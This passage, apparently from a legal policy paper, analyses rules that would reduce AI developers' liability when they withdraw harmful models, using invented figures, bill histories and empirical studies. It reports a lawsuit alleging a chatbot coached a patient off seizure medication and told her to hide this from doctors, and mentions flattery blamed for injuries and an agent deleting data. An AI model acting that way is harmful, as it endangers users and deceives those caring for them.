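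The developer cannot wait for ever to give up the model, because a court might order it to pay first. Under the Roman rule, however, it could contest every claim and give up the model only after losing. Some companies might act sooner to protect their reputations, and in the theoretical model in *Before It's Too Late* (2021), not every firm delays a recall after finding a defect. But releasing developers from liability when they give up a model would still increase what they could gain by waiting.

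Other developers would want to surrender early, before most victims had come forward. A developer that stores conversations may know far more than the public does about the harm its model has done. Suppose injured users have filed claims worth 30, but the company expects from its own records that claims worth another 500 will follow. If the model stayed in service, it would earn another 100 and do another 20 of harm. If surrender released every claim, the developer would give up 80 in future earnings, after paying for that harm, to escape 530 in damages, and the public would know about only 30 of the 530.

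Limiting the release to claims already filed would remove this advantage. Surrender would then save the developer 30 and cost it 80, so it would keep the model and continue to owe the rest. In this example, that is also better for society. But with a more harmful model, the same limit could leave the developer with too little reason to withdraw.

People often sue long after the event. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that she died earlier in 2026. Her parents sued in late October, more than eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If retiring the model had released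 OpenAI from all claims over it, they would have lost their claim before they filed it.

A surrender law would also have to specify whether it releases claims by governments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and five complaints that private plaintiffs filed at about the same time. Suppose the developer of the harmful model owed 25 of its 60 to state governments, and the law released only the claims of injured people. Withdrawing the model would save the developer 35, less than the 40 it would give up, so it would keep the model running. Releasing the states' claims as well would lead it to withdraw the model, but would also cancel penalties meant to deter it.

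L is uncertain even after everyone has sued, so the developer's decision depends on how much it expects to pay, including settlements. The owner of the *Dali* settled for many times the cap it had proposed. A developer that overestimated its liability might surrender a useful model to avoid damages it would never have had to pay.

### Rollbacks and successors

A developer would prefer to surrender as little as possible, and rolling back to the previous version usually costs it the least. Suppose the useful model's previous version would earn 95 instead of 100 and cause the same 20 in harm. Under ordinary liability, the developer has no reason to switch back. If a rollback counted as surrender, the developer would lose 5 in profit but escape a debt of 90. Past victims would lose their compensation even though the switch made future users no safer.

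A rollback is more valuable when the newer version caused the problem, but ordinary liability already encourages a developer to roll back if the lost profit is less than the damages it avoids. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o within days in April 2025, although no law offered to cancel what it owed. Cancelling liability for past harm would improve the decision only in a narrower set of cases. For example, if a rollback cost the developer 10 in profit and prevented 15 of harm, but the developer would have paid for only half that harm, it would avoid just 7.5 in damages and keep the newer version. Reducing its past liability by 3 in return for the rollback would be enough to change that decision, so cancelling all of it would be unnecessary.

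Replacing the model with a similar successor causes the same problem. Suppose the developer has a successor that would earn 90 and cause 110 in harm. Under ordinary liability, the developer keeps the old model because it would bring in 40 after damages, compared with 35 for the successor. Under a surrender rule, it would switch to escape its debt of 60. The switch would reduce both profit and harm by 10, so society would gain nothing, and the past victims would receive nothing. The developer would also have no reason to choose the full shutdown that made the rule attractive, because the successor is more profitable.

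If the successor were much safer, the developer would switch even without a release from liability. A successor that earned 90 and caused 20 of harm would bring in 80 after damages, twice as much as the old model.

Developers replace models so often that they could use a surrender rule routinely. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, even though GPT-5.1 was one of GPT-4o's successors. Suppose a developer retires four models a year, each with 5 in remaining profit and 50 in unpaid damages. By calling each retirement a surrender, it would give up 20 in profit a year and avoid 200 in damages. Requiring the developer to show that the successor no longer behaved in the harmful way would make this harder, but the developer would still receive a large reward for retirements it had already planned.

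### What users lose

V measures the developer's profit, but people can value an AI model at more than they pay for it. Ben-Shahar points out that a manufacturer ignores this extra value when it decides on a recall, so even ordinary liability can lead it to recall a product too readily. Withdrawing the harmful model makes society better off by 20 only if users lose no extra value. If they lose more than 20 of it, the model was worth keeping, and the release from liability produces the wrong result.

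The response to GPT-4o's retirement suggests that such losses can matter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting against the retirement, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. Some had earlier told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work. These complaints do not show how much users valued the model, and they may have valued it partly for the flattery that plaintiffs blame for their injuries.

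A successor that behaves like the old model reduces users' losses but is more likely to repeat the harm than a very different one. A surrender rule would not help the developer balance these effects, because the developer would receive the same release from liability whichever kind of successor it built.

In Spier's model, people who value a product highly should sometimes keep it despite the danger, and the manufacturer buys it back only from those who value it less. The developer of a hosted AI model could similarly end general access but let informed adults continue to use it. If that counted as surrender, the developer would lose little and escape liability for harm the model had already caused. If only complete withdrawal counted, the developer would have a reason to cut off users for whom the model was worth the risk.

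Users of a downloadable model decide whether to stop using it. Spier describes how the retailer Williams-Sonoma recovered all but two of nearly 1,000 faulty gas grills by offering buyers a refund and a gift certificate. BernzOMatic had much less success recovering heaters that had killed almost forty people. It offered $250 for each heater, which had sold for $35, but more than 7,000 of the 40,000 remained in use. A developer would probably do worse, because a model file is easy to copy.

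This changes the results for the harmful model. If four fifths of the future harm would come from copies that people had already downloaded, withdrawal would prevent only 24 of the 120 in harm. Society would be worse off if the developer gave up 100 in profit to prevent 24 in harm, but a release from liability would reward the developer for doing so.

The law could instead end the developer's liability for harm to people who keep using a downloaded model after a recall. Hua (2011), in *Product Recall and Liability*, studies a similar rule for ordinary products. The rule encourages consumers to return a recalled product, because they can't claim for injuries if they keep it. But a company that must reimburse more consumers may become less willing to announce a recall, so Hua finds that the rule may or may not produce more recalls. Applied to models, the rule would leave past victims' claims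 intact but would not protect a bystander hurt by somebody else's copy.

### Destroying or selling the model

The results also depend on what happens to the AI model after its developer gives it up. The analysis so far assumes that the victims receive nothing from the surrender. A court could instead sell the model and divide the money among them, as a trustee would with a surrendered ship. A buyer that could earn the same profit as the developer and would pay for the same share of future harm would offer at most V − qH.

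| | Harmful model | Useful model | Obsolete model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What past victims are owed | 60 | 90 | 1,000 |
| What they receive if the court destroys the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The most they receive if the court sells it | 40 | 80 | 5 |
| Future harm if the court sells it | 120 | 20 | As before |

The developer makes the same decision in either case, because it gives up the model and escapes the debt. Selling the useful model prevents most of the damage a surrender rule would otherwise do, since the public keeps the model and past victims recover up to 80 of the 90. Selling the harmful model leaves it in use, so the rule loses its benefit, and past victims still receive at least 20 less than under ordinary liability. Selling the obsolete model helps very little, because nobody will pay more than 5 for it.

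A court would therefore want to destroy harmful models and sell useful ones. To do so, it would have to estimate each model's future harm and compare that with the model's value. But a court that could do this would not need a surrender rule. It could order developers to withdraw harmful models, let them keep useful ones, and make them pay their past victims in full.

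## Partial relief for developers who withdraw

Withdrawal may be worthwhile for a developer with far less than a full release from liability. In the earlier example, the developer of the harmful model gave up 40 by withdrawing it but escaped a debt of 60. A smaller reward could reduce punitive damages or liability for future harm without reducing victims' compensation.

Two prominent American bills to protect AI developers from lawsuits, the federal RISE Act and California's SB 813, did not reward withdrawal. Evidence from other fields suggests that relief can change how companies behave, but the two most successful programmes forgave penalties and still let victims sue for their losses.

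The four rules discussed first are illustrations, not published proposals. Their figures are invented, and amounts without a currency are in millions of dollars.

### Lower punitive damages

A rule could reduce the punitive damages a developer owes if it stops serving every version of a harmful model within 30 days of learning of the danger. The developer would have to keep the weights and conversation records as evidence, and get a court's permission before offering the model again. Victims would still receive full compensatory damages, which avoids the main objection to a surrender rule.

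Plaintiffs would lose punitive damages, and some people with good claims might never sue. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so fewer of them would take a case with modest provable losses if punitive damages were unlikely.

Suppose the developer of a harmful model would give up 40 by withdrawing it, and expects to pay 50 in punitive damages on top of the 60 it owes in compensation. It would withdraw the model if doing so cut the punitive damages by 45, but not if it cut them by 25. A developer that expected only 20 in punitive damages would keep the model running even if the law forgave all 20. Reducing punitive damages for withdrawal therefore gives the most relief to developers that behaved worst and none to a careful developer that faced no punitive damages.

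A court could stop developers from claiming credit for routine retirements by refusing the reduction if the developer had already scheduled the retirement. Minnesota's approach, in which juries consider what the defendant did after discovering its misconduct, is harder to exploit because it sets no fixed reward. But for the same reason, it gives developers less certainty when deciding whether to withdraw a model.

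### Copies that others keep running

A legislature could widen the recall rule that Hua studied so that the developer of a published model owed nothing for injuries after a recall, even to bystanders. To qualify, the developer would have to stop distributing the weights, ask hosting sites to remove them, warn the users it could reach, and publish a safer version if it had one. It would still owe damages for injuries before the recall.

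Later losses would fall on the people who kept running the model, or on bystanders if those people could not pay. This is fair enough when an adult knowingly ignores the recall and is hurt by their own copy, but bystanders had no say in whether the model kept running. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson proposes a separate shield that would protect users of AI from negligence claims, though not from liability for reckless or intentional misuse. If a legislature adopted both shields, a bystander hurt by careless use of a recalled model might have nobody to sue.

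The rule could also encourage developers to publish dangerous models. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer 10 in the first month and nothing afterwards, while the copies would cause 5 of harm in that month and 45 later. A developer liable for all the harm would lose 40, so it would not publish. If a recall ended its liability for later harm, it could publish the model, recall it after a month, pay 5 in damages and keep 5. The people hurt later would bear the other 45 unless they could recover it from whoever ran the copies.

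A legislature could prevent the worst of this by protecting developers only from liability for dangers that reasonable testing before release would not have revealed. It could also preserve bystanders' claims. These limits would make the protection narrow, but a developer that publishes weights knows from the start that it cannot get them back.

### A release in return for a fund

A developer could instead earn a full release by withdrawing the model and paying into a fund for its victims. An independent administrator would set the amount and pay the claims. The developer would know what it owed and avoid the cost of defending hundreds of lawsuits.

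Both sides can gain from the savings on legal costs. Suppose a victim would win $900,000 in court and pay a third of it to a lawyer, keeping $600,000. If a fund paid $700,000 and the victim needed no lawyer, the victim would be $100,000 better off and the developer would pay $200,000 less. But the victim would lose the chance of punitive damages and a public trial, which some bereaved families want more than the money.

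If the fund is too small, victims bear the shortfall, and the developer has good reason to understate the likely claims. In the earlier example of a company that expected far more claims than users had filed, a fund of 30 would pay the users who had already filed and leave nothing for later claimants. The administrator would therefore need access to the developer's conversation logs and the power to demand more money later.

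A developer can already settle with anyone who agrees. A new law would also let it bind people who refuse its offer or have not yet realised that the model harmed them. That power makes the release valuable to the developer, but it is also the part of the rule most dangerous to victims. Releasing the developer only from the claims of people the fund had paid would be safer, but it would reduce the reward for withdrawing.

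### Losing relief because of what the developer knew

All these rules need an exception for developers that knew of the danger and carried on. Roman law and American shipping law have a similar exception for owners. A developer could lose all relief if it failed to withdraw the model within 30 days after its senior staff learned of the danger, or would have learned of it from reasonable testing. It would then have full liability under ordinary law, and its victims would bear none of the loss.

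A test of actual knowledge would reward developers for not looking for dangers, as the Roman test could. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ramakrishnan already expects ordinary liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A knowledge test could discourage them further, because any study that found a danger would start the 30-day period. Counting what the developer should have known would reduce the problem, but a court would have to decide which tests a reasonable company would have run on a new kind of system.

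A developer that misses the deadline has lost all its relief by day 31, so the rule gives it no further reason to withdraw. Relief that shrank each week would preserve some incentive, but only while the remaining amount exceeded what the developer would lose by withdrawing. After two weeks, a reduction of 50 that fell by 5 a week would no longer be enough to make the developer of the harmful model withdraw it.

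### Would jurors respect the conditions?

Juries would often have to decide whether a developer had met these conditions. Jurors who knew that one finding would cost an injured person a large sum might be tempted to find the opposite. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this temptation in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* using what they call liability cliffs, rules under which a small change in a party's share of the fault causes a large change in who pays.

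In one study, 199 Americans recruited online each considered two of four invented cases, such as an AI agent that deleted a business's data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault. Before a third round, two thirds of them learned about a rule under which a small change in fault can sharply change the payout. Under one such rule, a victim with any share of the fault receives nothing. A calculator on the screen showed how their percentages translated into money.

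Few participants changed sides. In the groups that had learned about a cliff, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not. Across the four rules tested combined, learning about a cliff made a judgment for the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a statistically significant effect.

Participants who did cross a threshold usually gave a new reason based on the facts and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold for making the deployer pay all the damages. They justified this by assuming the company had promised to keep the data safe, which the case did not mention. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and repeated their own earlier explanation almost word for word.

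This is only modest reassurance for a conditional rule. Many participants were never near a point where a small change in their judgment would sharply change the outcome. For the rule that bars recovery by any victim at fault, only 23% of judgments started in the range the researchers considered suitable for testing it. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate together. Jurors may also find it easier to be generous when asked whether the company should have known than when asked about percentages.

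The experiment also found that 69 of 190 participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. This matters for any rule that counts giving up the model toward what the developer owes. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments. Part of this shift was rescaling, because the remaining parties' shares had to add up to 100%. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or user received more than rescaling explains.

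One participant raised the victim's share of the blame from 10% to 25% and lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%. On a $100,000 loss, that could reduce the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim collect the full award from any company or user that carelessly deployed or used the AI. This would help the victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

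None of the cases involved a withdrawn model. Jurors who hear that the developer has removed the chatbot might feel that the culprit has already been dealt with, or they might take the removal as an admission of guilt.

### Bills that offer protection for safety measures

Recent American bills would protect developers for steps they take before anyone is hurt. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products at work. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer must first publish and maintain a model card, which gives basic facts about a model and its performance, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. The developer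 may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. The immunity does not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

Lummis argues that professionals should check an AI system's answers and take responsibility for their own advice. A patient harmed by a doctor's use of AI could therefore still sue the doctor. But if the doctor had relied on the system reasonably, the patient might recover damages from neither the doctor nor the developer.

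California's SB 813 originally offered broader protection. The March 2025 version gave developers a defence to claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model and the certificate was valid when the injury happened. The defence did not cover intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) warned that immunity makes people less careful and can "force injured parties to absorb losses for which they are not responsible". It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

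Legislators weakened the protection and then removed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a later version in which certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could rebut that presumption. The bill that became law in 2026 has no such presumption. It gives a state agency until 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent organisations that assess AI risks.

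| Bill | What earns protection | What the developer gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publishing and updating safety documents | Immunity from some claims when professionals use the AI | In a Senate committee |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | A certificate valid at the time of injury | A defence to claims for injury and property damage | Replaced |
| SB 813, later version | The same | A presumption of reasonable care | Removed |
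| SB 813, as enacted | Nothing | Nothing | Law since 2026 |

No version of either bill made withdrawal a condition of protection, and both bills could have discouraged it. In the decision model, immunity lowers the share of future harm that a developer pays for, which makes the developer more likely to keep a harmful model running. The original SB 813 would have partly offset this, because a certifier could cancel a model's certificate, exposing the developer to claims over later injuries. That would have given the developer a reason to withdraw the model, but withdrawal would not have changed its liability for earlier injuries.

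A White House initiative comes closer to rewarding what a company does after an incident. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that in November 2026 a task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. The advice covers the following 12 months. It does not reward withdrawing a model or limit liability in lawsuits by victims.

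Other proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). After winning both chambers in the November elections, Democrats began preparing bills that include company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). The RISE Act will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it, and its prospects in the next Congress look poor.

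### How much should developers owe in the first place?

The case for relief depends partly on whether developers would otherwise owe too much or too little. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks they would owe too little. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, he argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. The worst disasters could cost more than any company could pay or insure against, which is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the larger risk the developer took, even if it acted without malice.

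Suppose each month of service carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion more than the developer could pay. The developer then imposes an average of $1 million a month in losses it will never have to cover. Damages based on this risk would come to $12 million after a year, but only $3 million if the developer withdrew the model after three months. Since prompt withdrawal would already reduce the bill, a further discount would undercharge the developer for the risk it had imposed. In practice, courts would struggle to estimate the risk, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional.

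Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for claims against AI developers. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems, can greatly benefit people other than the developer and its customers, and courts applying negligence consider those benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. But he would strengthen negligence by having courts allow more claims for economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. He would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong.

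If negligence were the only basis for claims, relief for withdrawal would help only companies that had been careless. Ramakrishnan also argues that no change to liability rules can adequately stop developers from avoiding knowledge of their own risks. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating those risks. If he is right, relief for withdrawal would come too late, because a developer that never looked for a danger would have no reason to withdraw.

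In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues for limiting liability. Ball says American innovation has flourished where liability was limited, citing vaccines, rocket launches and social media, and worries that unrestricted lawsuits could halt progress in software. But Ball doubts that AI developers can or should keep software's traditional protection indefinitely. One compromise would protect developers that meet industry safety standards. Alternatively, AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers and provide compensation for third parties. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

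A reader replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer does not pay, the injured bystander bears the loss, even though the developer was more to blame and could more easily have prevented the harm. That is a strong objection to any relief that reduces victims' compensation. Ball's proposals could overcome it only if developers had to guarantee payment to third parties, which would make their protection from tort claims worth much less.

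Ball and Weil also disagree about how much liability can do to prevent disasters. Ball thinks managers tend not to think about extreme risks, so liability alone has little effect on their decisions. Weil's method would make companies pay for those risks in ordinary cases. No court has applied it to an AI developer.

### Does relief change what companies do?

The best evidence that relief can work comes from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation begins. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined two decades of federal cartel cases. Discoveries jumped soon after 1993, as expected if the promise helped to expose existing cartels, and later fell below their earlier level, as expected if it also deterred new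 ones. Miller's estimates imply that the rate of detection rose by about 62% and that companies formed cartels about 59% less often. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on Miller's model of cartel behavior.

A cartel member confesses partly because another member might confess first, and only the first to confess escapes prosecution. An AI developer acting alone has no accomplice who could confess first, although it may fear a whistleblower. Companies in the leniency programme must also still compensate victims. Under a law passed in 2004, a company that confesses and cooperates with the plaintiffs owes them their actual losses, while other cartel members can owe three times as much. This supports reducing punitive damages, but not compensation, for a developer that withdraws a model.

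Medical apology laws show that relief can fail even when the reasoning behind it sounds sensible. Most US states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of a national insurer's records of claims against 90% of the doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The laws made little difference among surgeons.

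The researchers suggest that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would not otherwise have discovered. This is close to Ben-Shahar's worry that people treat a recall as a confession. Keeping a withdrawal out of evidence, as Rule 407 often does, will not stop a user from reading about it and calling a lawyer. But the comparison is loose, because a doctor apologises privately to one patient, while a developer withdraws a popular chatbot in public regardless of the law. The study also measured lawsuits and payments, not whether doctors apologised more often.

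Of the three, the US environmental audit policy comes closest to rewarding withdrawal, because a company must fix the problem as well as report it. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own audit must normally report it within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company meets all the conditions, the agency waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit, the agency waives 75% of that part. In both cases, the agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

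Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. In a 2011 study, they found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to report, so some of the improvement may come from differences between companies that volunteer and those that don't. The 2008 result suggests that a discount works best when a company believes the authorities might otherwise catch it. For AI, somebody outside the developer would have to be looking for harmful behaviour.

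The audit policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, such as pollution that badly injured people. A discount for withdrawing a model after it had seriously hurt users would reward developers in a situation the agency chose to leave out. The policy is a better precedent for a developer that finds a dangerous flaw through its own testing and withdraws the model before anyone is seriously hurt.
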